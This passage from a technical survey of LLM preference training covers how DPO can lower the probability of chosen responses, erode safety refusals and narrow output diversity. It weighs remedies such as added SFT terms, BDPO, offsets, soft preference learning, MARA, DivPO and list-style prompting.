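Much of the lost probability can go to whatever the model already found most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. The table shows one unit step that only lowers the rejected response, for a model with a separate logit for each response:

| Response | Common rejected response, before | After | Rare rejected response, before | After |
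|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 40% | 57% | 80% | 89% |
| Chosen | 15% | 17% | 15% | 9% |
| Another | 5% | 5% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Rejected | 40% | 21% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Lowering the probability of a common rejected response frees enough probability for the chosen response to gain. Lowering a rare one frees almost nothing, but the step still raises the most likely response's logit more than the others, so that response takes probability from the rest. In this simple model, DPO's upward push on the chosen response would cancel this effect. In a real model, the chosen and rejected responses diverge after a few words. From then on, the two pushes apply to different next-token predictions, so they don't fully cancel.

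### Pairs that share most of their wording

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when both responses become less likely. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After a small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by about

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w|x) \approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l|x) \approx c\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

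where $c$ is a positive number. If $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$, the chosen response loses $c$ and the rejected one loses $4c$. With the two squared lengths swapped, both responses become more likely, which is a problem if the rejected one is harmful.

The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ tends to be large when the responses share many tokens. For example, the chosen response might be "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one the same sentence with "Negative" in place of "Positive". If "sentiment" has a probability of 90% after "Positive" and 60% after "Negative", raising the chosen response pushes the logit of "sentiment" up by 0.1, and lowering the rejected one pushes it down by 0.4. If the model treats the two contexts as nearly the same, the net push is −0.3, and the later shared words can lose probability in the same way. Words before the difference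 aren't affected.

Yuan and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 small. The chosen response gained probability only when the whole answer was the single word "Positive" or "Negative". It lost probability when a shared ending followed, and lost more when the ending was longer.

Shared wording is a poor warning sign in ordinary data, however. Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen responses became more likely in almost every group, including those with the most similar wording. A measure based on hidden states worked much better:

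$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden states over the chosen and the rejected response. Chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, because a longer response adds more hidden states to $H_l$.

### Whether trained models rank the pairs correctly

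A preference-trained model can still assign a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that four widely used models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, assigned the chosen response a higher probability in only 40 to 42% of pairs in one validation set. This is partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers a response's probability. When they compared the average log-probability per token instead, the chosen response scored higher in 53 to 54% of pairs, which is still close to chance.

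They also trained three models with DPO themselves. By the time the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The DPO loss depends on how far the policy has shifted toward the preferred response relative to the reference model, so it can fall while the rejected response remains more likely. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 50 higher than the preferred one, which can easily happen with long responses, then at β = 0.1 the order reverses only when the loss falls below −log σ(5), or 0.0067. At a loss of 0.127, which looks like good progress, training has closed only 20 of the 50.

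A model that ranks two responses wrongly doesn't necessarily write bad responses, since it may rarely produce either of the two. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on test data kept improving.

These accuracies describe models from 2023 and early 2024, and a newer experiment had nearly the opposite problem. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 549 easily distinguished pairs. The loss combined DPO, averaged per token, with an SFT term on the chosen response. The gap grew by 6 to 14 log units per token, depending on the numerical precision of the measurement. Even the lower figure is a factor of about 400 per token, enough to reverse almost any wrong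 ranking.

More than 96% of that gap came from making the rejected responses less likely, while the chosen ones stayed about as likely as before. The model was still as good at extracting details from financial filings, but it lost 3.5 points on writing tool calls and 30 points on a task that required a single short label. The preference data had no examples of the label task, and most of its chosen responses were long prose. Yuan did not train a model without the SFT term, so the experiment can't show which part of the loss function caused the declines.

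### Near misses and near-duplicates

The warnings about similar pairs don't necessarily contradict the earlier experiments in which models learned more from plausible wrong answers than from obvious ones, because those experiments concern different kinds of similarity. The wrong answers that helped most in Hamdan and Yuret's experiments belonged to the same question, and those that Di and colleagues generated looked well reasoned. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, call a rejected response "hard" if its reward is close to the chosen one's. None of these kinds of similarity requires the two responses to share their wording or produce similar hidden states.

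Suppose the chosen summary is "The bridge closed in March for repairs". Both "The bridge closed in May for repairs" and "Repairs shut the bridge from May" give the same plausible but wrong month. The first shares the ending "for repairs" with the chosen summary, so training against it may also lower the probability of those words in the correct answer. The second avoids that overlap and should be safer, though no experiment has compared such pairs directly. The paired refusals in the safety experiment were similar in almost every way, including quality, so training on them risked displacement and the model could learn little from them.

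Rejected responses can also be too easy. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, traces the squeezing effect to rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. Cai and colleagues got better results from less likely failed programs, but those programs were real attempts at the task and probably nowhere near as unlikely as text that training has almost eliminated. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), lowering a rejected response's probability is useful until the response becomes extremely unlikely, after which further lowering mostly does harm. The same pair can therefore be useful early in training and harmful later.

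### Signs to watch

Developers should plot the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, because the gap alone hides displacement. *ACPO* (2026) gives an example from DPO training of image-and-text models. The implicit reward of the chosen responses rose briefly, then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to −25. A developer watching only the gap, which was about 27, would have missed the decline in the chosen responses' reward.

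The log-probability of a chosen response can fall without harm to the model. Probabilities add up to 1, so a model that learns to write something better than the chosen response may have to make the chosen one less likely. A developer has to sample new responses and read them to find out where the probability went. Mathematics needs particular care because few responses are correct, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes.

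Total log-probabilities favour short responses, so it helps to also plot averages per token and check whether the rejected responses are systematically longer. The tests should also include tasks that the preference data doesn't cover, since that is where Yuan found the largest loss. Automatic scoring needs checking too. Partway through that experiment, extraction accuracy seemed to have fallen to 62% but was really 99%. The model had started to write "1" instead of "Item 1", which the strict scorer counted as wrong.

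### Remedies and their evidence

The most common remedy adds an SFT term, $-\alpha \log \pi(y_w|x)$, to the DPO loss. Yuan and colleagues found that the losses they tested with an explicit SFT term consistently raised the chosen log-probability. However, this term can dominate the DPO term. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, its gradient initially pushes up the chosen log-probability 20 times as strongly as DPO's does, and the ratio grows as the weight on DPO's gradient shrinks. A variant called DPOP applies a penalty only when the chosen response's probability falls below its probability under the reference model.

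Cho and colleagues instead limit what training can gain from lowering the rejected response. Their method, BDPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l|x) = \lambda \, \pi(y_l|x) + (1-\lambda) \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)$$

At λ = 0.5, even eliminating the rejected response only halves the mixture from its starting value, which widens the gap by at most 0.69β. Any further gain has to come from the chosen response. With a single pair, the chosen response can't fall below half its starting probability as long as the loss keeps decreasing. The table shows scores on instruction following (IFEval) and mathematics (GSM8K):

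| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO scored highest each time, but it beat the next-best loss in the table by only 0.7 to 0.9 points, and each result comes from a single training run.

Of the remedies for catastrophic displacement, filtering has the most direct evidence. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling, and they rose more than when the model was trained on all the data with an added SFT term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Filtering discards most of the labels, so it makes more sense to avoid collecting pairs of near-identical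 refusals.

An offset adjusts the gap to the strength of the preference. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) subtracts $\Delta = \alpha \log(\text{score}_w - \text{score}_l)$ from the gap inside DPO's logistic function. At α = 1, a pair whose scores differ by 4 starts with a weight of 0.80 instead of DPO's 0.50, while one that differs by 0.1 starts at 0.09. The offset therefore gives close pairs little weight when scores are on a small scale. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, it cut the toxicity of a model's text almost in half, while DPO barely reduced it. On summaries, its win rate against DPO was only 48 to 62%, depending on the sampling temperature. A larger α could raise the reward further but moved the model further from the reference.

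Even with an offset, the loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can't guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely. IPO, an alternative to DPO that aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one, can't guarantee this either. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too.

Zou and colleagues use hard preference sampling, which picks one rejected response per prompt with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. If the rejected responses have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the method picks the best one 99% of the time at γ = 5 and the worst one 99% of the time at γ = −5. They raise γ from −5 to 5 during training, so training begins with easy comparisons.

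On conversations from the HH-RLHF dataset, a language model judged this method better than DPO in 59% of comparisons and worse in 14%. On 30 prompts, human raters gave it 3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for DPO. Scores from a separate reward model did not improve. Zou and colleagues emphasize that the gap in implicit reward grew from 0.35 to 2.72, which they interpret as a sign of fewer harmful responses. Lowering the probability of rejected responses can produce the same increase, so the larger gap is weak evidence that the model writes better responses.

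Broader comparisons give little reason to expect large gains from changing the loss. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, five times each, and none was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple tests. The best variant scored 53.9% and DPO scored 49.8%, so five runs may have been too few to confirm a real difference. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found no consistent advantage for four alternatives, including IPO, on a task of writing product reviews. These comparisons measured task scores, which might not reveal a collapse in refusals like the one in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

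## Balancing varied outputs against fit to stated preferences

A preference-trained model can keep its chosen responses likely and its refusals intact, and still give nearly the same answer every time. A slight majority among raters is enough to cause this. Suppose a model writes two condolence messages equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two rewards then differ by log(0.6/0.4), or log 1.5. The formula for the optimal policy gives the odds

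$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)} \, e^{(\log 1.5)/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model writes the first message 60% of the time, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. At β = 0.1 the odds are $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, and the model writes it 98% of the time. The table shows how often the model gives the majority's choice for other splits:

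| Raters who prefer the first response | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the general result and noted that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* suggests interpreting the exponent by treating the reference model as a prior belief and the rewards as evidence. The evidence from raters is then counted once at β = 1 and ten times at β = 0.1.

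DPO has the same optimum only if the data record the disagreement. Many datasets have a single label per pair, so a 60% preference looks unanimous, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the model's odds of producing the chosen response over the rejected one grow without limit.

### What β does and does not control

When the better of two responses is also the rarer one, β decides which of them the trained model writes more often. They are equally common in the optimal policy when

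$$\beta = \frac{r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}$$

In the first grief example, the religious message had a reward of 2 and a reference probability of 10%, and the secular one had a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 40%. The two are equally likely when β is 1/log 4, or about 0.72. The secular message is more common above that value, and the religious one is more common below it.

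GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when two responses have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities, whatever the value of β. If the reference model produces one correct proof 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, whether β is 1 or 0.001. In mathematics and code, all correct answers usually earn the same reward.

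GX-Chen and colleagues show that with either direction of the KL penalty, the optimal policy can be varied or narrow, depending on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. In both cases, the optimal policy never raises the probability of a rare response relative to an equally rewarded common one. The usual intuition about KL direction, a popular explanation of mode collapse, therefore doesn't carry over to the KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this intuition as the idea that the "reverse" KL of reinforcement learning lets a model settle on one good region, while the "forward" KL of SFT spreads probability over all of them.

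### Other causes of narrowing

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which it had produced more often from the start. The task had no raters, so rater preferences can't explain the result. The optimum would have preserved the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, which suggests that the training process itself adds some narrowing.

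Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mechanism. When training maximizes the average reward, the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes changes over time as

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$, its reward minus the current average. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, but the right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.10, so the more common one pulls ahead just because training sees it more often.

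They conclude that collapse is inevitable, even with equal rewards, but their equation implies a slower process than that conclusion suggests. Starting from this example, the equation predicts that the ratio will rise from 1.5 to about 3.7 by the time only 2% of answers are wrong. The drift then slows because the advantages shrink as wrong answers disappear. Real training estimates advantages from small samples, and chance differences between samples can push the model further. A KL penalty counteracts this by pulling the ratio toward the reference model's.

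Raters' tastes are another cause. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer dataset that raters had judged equally correct. The response that a base model (one without preference training) found more likely tended to get a higher helpfulness rating, and α came out at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model.

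Substituting this reward into the optimal policy raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, so two equally useful jokes no longer keep their reference ratio. If the reference model produces them 60% and 40% of the time, then with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 the exponent is 6.7 and the first joke's share rises to 94%. More data would not help, because a perfectly estimated reward still contains the bias, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out.

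The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total, so the exponent of 6.7 is only an illustration. Equally correct responses can also differ in clarity, and raters may prefer typical text partly because it is clearer.

### Where in training the variety disappears

Variety can also disappear before any preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured it after each stage of training for Olmo 3, whose developers released every intermediate model. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The Think version learned in SFT from 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT model and then learned from 2.2 million examples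 with more varied sources. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left | 38% | 34% |

Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of methods but lost variety at different stages. SFT left Think with so little variety that DPO could remove hardly any more. Instruct's SFT restored a median of 40% of what Think's SFT had lost, which left more for DPO to remove. This difference helps reconcile conflicting reports. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, until all the answers to a given question meant the same thing for 40 to 79% of TruthfulQA questions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that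 SFT can increase or decrease diversity, depending on the model and the dataset.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of sources in the SFT data. That is plausible, but Think and Instruct also differ in their starting points and in whether the examples include reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of sources. Both versions ended up about equally narrow, so more varied SFT data may only postpone the loss of variety if an ordinary DPO stage follows.

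Their results are also evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning inevitably collapses diversity. The reinforcement learning stages had no KL penalty, yet diversity rose slightly in Think. Six other versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity. However, they solved only 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think, so some of their diversity came from wrong answers.

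### Measuring both sides

The usual measures of fit to preferences don't detect narrowing, and some give narrower models higher scores. In the example of the two condolence messages, if the reference model writes each half the time, the policy trained at β = 1 beats it in 51% of comparisons, and the one trained at β = 0.1 beats it in 55%. The policy trained at β = 0.1 wins more often because it nearly always writes the message the majority prefers.

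Agreement with held-out comparisons can't distinguish the two policies, since both rank the messages in the same order. The highest possible agreement on this prompt is 60%, because at least 40% of raters disagree with any fixed ranking. A developer should compare a score with that maximum, and estimating the maximum requires several raters per pair.

The advantage of the narrow model depends on users seeing one answer each. The table shows how many users see the message they prefer at least once:

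| Answers shown | Trained at β = 1 | Trained at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 60% |
| 2 | 76% | 61% |
| 10 | over 99% | 66% |

A developer can measure coverage by drawing several answers to each prompt and counting the groups of raters who find at least one of them acceptable. Reporting the result for each group is useful because an average can hide a minority that never gets a suitable answer.

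Semantic variety is easier to measure, since it needs no raters. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the developer averages the distances between the vectors. The Vendi score, which Karouzos and colleagues also used, estimates the effective number of different answers:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between answers, divided by the number of answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen completely different ones score 16. If the two condolence messages count as completely different, the policy trained at β = 1 scores 1.96 and the one trained at β = 0.1 scores 1.09. Across the 15 tasks, Olmo 3 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

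Counting different words or phrases can give the opposite result from measuring distance in meaning. On story prompts, Think's score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model had learned to tell similar stories in different words. But distances between vectors don't show which viewpoints have disappeared. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Hivemind* that scalable ways to measure diversity remain limited, especially beyond repeated samples from one model.

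When a program can check the answers, pass@k shows whether the variety is useful. On the HumanEval programming tasks, Think scored higher than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% vs. 81.2%) but lower with 16 (95.7% vs. 98.2%). Taking the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's 16 answers were nearly always the same.

Looking at default answers also doesn't show whether a user can get something else by asking. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning all made that side dominant by default. With more training, the models also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to. Most failures came from no longer recognizing which answer matched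 the request, and few were outright refusals. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the default.

A narrow default might be acceptable if users could override it, so a developer should test both the default and whether users can override it. But these models learned from deliberately one-sided data, and the loss may be smaller with the mixed data that developers normally use.

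### Changing the objective

A higher β makes the trained model more varied, but it also keeps more of the reference model's poor responses. Slocum and colleagues trace this to the KL penalty doing two jobs. It rewards entropy, and it penalizes responses that the reference model finds unlikely. Their method, soft preference learning, gives each job its own weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) + \beta_H \, H(\pi) - \beta_{\text{ref}} \, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

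$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, and $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over the policy's responses. With equal weights, this is the standard objective. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta_{\text{ref}}/\beta_H} \, e^{r/\beta_H}$, so in the 60/40 example the policy gives the first message 60% of the time when $\beta_H$ = 1, even if $\beta_{\text{ref}}$ stays at 0.1.

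That setting also nearly removes the reference model's influence, because it lowers the exponent on that model's probabilities to 0.1. A garbled message that is a billion times less likely than a good one under the reference model becomes only eight times less likely, unless its reward is also much lower. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declines when $\beta_H$ is large and that intermediate values work best. At $\beta_H$ = 0.2, the model would write the first message 88% of the time.

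The method resembles raising the temperature, but it acts on whole responses, while ordinary temperature applies to every token. Small risks at each token therefore add up. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, 87% of 200-token answers would contain some. When Slocum and colleagues asked for stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming her Dr. Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, the model varied the name but also produced strings of non-words.

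Soft preference learning did at least as well as DPO with a higher temperature on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 10% more of the hardest GSM8K problems than ordinary DPO, but ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Compared with ordinary DPO, it therefore mostly trades quality for diversity. It improves both only for developers who would otherwise raise the temperature.

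GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. Their method, MARA, takes every response that scores above a threshold and gives it

$$\bar r(x,y) = r(x,z) + \beta \, \big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

where $z$ is the good response that the reference model finds most likely. The bonus for rarity cancels the reference probability in the optimal policy, so all good responses become equally likely. In the task with the integers 1 and 2, many runs learned to give both about equally often, with no loss of correctness.

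MARA improves both variety and fit to preferences when a program can identify every good answer. The evidence is weaker for open-ended writing, where the gain in variety depends on how diversity is measured. On open-ended requests, the better of two versions of MARA scored 1.60 with a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It also gave more distinct kinds of answer per prompt (4.6 compared with 4.0), but the average distance in meaning between answers was the same for both methods.

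### Rewarding rare but good responses

Developers who use DPO can make a similar change when they choose pairs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced DivPO, which samples many responses to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. The chosen response is the rarest of those near the top of the score range, and the rejected response is the most common of those near the bottom. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 20% of that range, any response that scores above 8 is eligible to be chosen.

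When asked to invent a person with a name, a city of birth and an occupation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. All correctly formatted answers counted as equally good. The table gives the percentage of valid answers with a unique attribute, averaged over the three attributes. In online training, the current model generates the response pairs at every step.

| Training | Unique attributes | Valid answers |
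|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| SFT | 17.4% | 99.6% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The fall from 24.1% to 20.4% with ordinary DPO is not clear evidence of narrowing, because the trained model gave more than twice as many valid answers and repeats become more common as a sample grows. Online DPO did narrow the model, from about 1,100 different values per attribute before training to about 850 after.

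DivPO increases diversity here with almost no loss of quality, because any properly formatted person is acceptable. In a harder test, where the model had to list five keywords for a story, DivPO with a threshold of 30% used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its reward was 6.4% lower. It improved on the untrained model in both diversity and reward. For any given reward, DivPO's outputs were at least as varied as those of DPO with a different β or the untrained model at a different temperature. A developer who switches from DPO to DivPO gives up some quality for variety, but less than by changing β or the temperature.

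DivPO also depends on the reward model more than ordinary DPO does. If the reward model overrates a strange response, that response is likely to be the rarest in the good group, and DivPO will choose it.

Reinforcement learning can reward variety within the group of responses it samples for each prompt. Sinha and colleagues divide each response's reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct and earn a reward of 1, but six answer "1" and two answer "2". Their rewards become 1.33 and 4, so training raises the probability of "2". In theory, each answer's probability becomes proportional to its original reward. On a small grid with four equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO settled on one, while this version reached all four and came about nine times closer to the target distribution.

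This improves both variety and fit to preferences when rewards are either 0 or 1 and a program can tell whether two answers are the same. With partial rewards, it can favor poor answers. If one excellent answer earns 1 and a hundred poor ones earn 0.1 each, the model should, by the same theory, give a poor answer 91% of the time. The method also has no effect on essays, because no two are identical and all the rewards therefore grow by the same factor.

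*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) measures how much free-text answers differ in meaning. Its method, MoDA, prompts the model six times, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", and compares the answers. Each answer gets a reward for quality, plus a bonus for its distance from the nearest other answer if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. Without that condition, a model could get the bonus by writing something irrelevant. Further penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages.

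MoDA raised the average distance between answers to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for the best version of DivPO, and its average score on seven general benchmarks was 7 points higher. The trained model named 40 different shades when asked 100 times for a shade of blue, more than twice as many as before training. Since the roles are part of the prompt, a developer can leave them out when a question has one correct answer.

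MoDA scores higher on both diversity and general ability in these results. However, training rewards nearly the same distance that the evaluation measures, so the measured gain in diversity may be larger than the gain a reader would see. Much of the gain in general ability may also come from the quality reward, which would probably help even without a bonus for variety.

### Asking for several answers

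Changing the prompt can recover some variety without further training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for five jokes about coffee, for example, and the probability of each. A model whose outputs have narrowed repeats its most likely joke when asked for one joke five times, but its most likely list of five jokes contains different ones. In creative writing, this prompting method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and human ratings by 25.7%.

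This prompt may not need the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a prompt that asks only for all the answers, using questions that have many. With up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the correct ones when it stated probabilities and 92.4% when it didn't. GPT-4o covered 87.2% with probabilities and 92.8% without. The joint prompts that Zhang, Milli and colleagues used to produce candidate sets also ask for several answers, but not for probabilities.

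Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time can't undo the narrowing of outputs. They base this on a test in which switching off Think's reasoning lowered its accuracy without restoring variety. But they drew each answer separately, so the test doesn't rule out that prompts asking for a list could restore it. When asked for five answers, a model may include ones it rarely gives when asked for one.

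For open-ended requests, asking the model for a list of answers improves both variety and fit to stated preferences, with small drawbacks. The user has to read several answers or choose one, and quality falls if the list is too long. A list doesn't help someone who asks an ordinary question and gets the default answer that the majority prefers.

### When narrowing is useful

Removing wrong answers also makes a model's outputs less varied. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from other losses of diversity by measuring diversity among correct answers only. Loss among correct answers made up less than 10% of the total loss on HumanEval, 38% on another set of programming tasks, about 60% in mathematics and 83% in instruction following. For a question with one correct answer, a developer can let the model's answers become less varied as long as the most common one is right. On TruthfulQA,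 taking the most common of 16 answers lowered accuracy because the models often repeated the same misconception.

Responses to dangerous requests should vary even less. A model that refuses 98.3% of the time, as at β = 0.1 in the 60/40 example, has a 58% chance of complying at least once in 50 attempts. An attacker needs only one success, so the developer wants the refusal rate as close to 100% as possible.

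Narrowing the range of outputs also helps when disagreement is only noise. Raters disagree on about 37% of comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that much of this is random error. Favouring the majority then corrects mistakes, as a vote does. The developer has to rule out a real difference in values before relying on this.

One value of β can't suit all these prompts. Dierking and colleagues propose maximizing reward subject to a target for how often each perspective should appear, with targets set only for prompts where several perspectives are legitimate. For example, a developer could require that half of all condolence messages be religious and half secular, and training would still favour the best-written messages of each kind. In their experiment, this method raised the reward on one cultural dimension while bringing the mix of views on another closer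 to its target. Someone still has to choose the target, which is a value judgment that can't be derived from the comparisons.

### From one round of training to the next

Developers often sample the next round's candidates from the model they have just trained. In the 60/40 example, the starting model writes both kinds of message in 88% of candidate sets with K = 4. After training at β = 0.1, only 7% of sets contain both. In the other 93%, raters compare four messages of the same kind, so the 40% who prefer the other kind cannot express that preference.

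If the developer also makes the trained model the new reference model and the raters' preferences stay the same, the optimal odds rise from 58 to 1 to about 3,300 to 1. Only about one candidate set in 830 would then contain both messages. Keeping the original reference model prevents this compounding, but informative candidates would still be scarce. To get more of them, the developer needs another source of candidates, such as a joint prompt, an earlier version of the model or several different models.

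In the experiment with invented people, ordinary DPO, with pairs drawn once before training, left 20.4% of attributes unique. Online DPO, which samples new pairs during training, left 8.5%, even though the pairs only taught the model to prefer valid answers to invalid ones. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that in online training the data become less diverse along with the model. The single prompt used in the task may exaggerate this effect. Fresh sampling doesn't always reduce diversity, however. Online SFT was hardly worse than ordinary SFT, and with DivPO, fresh sampling raised the share of unique attributes from 45.0% to 54.1%.
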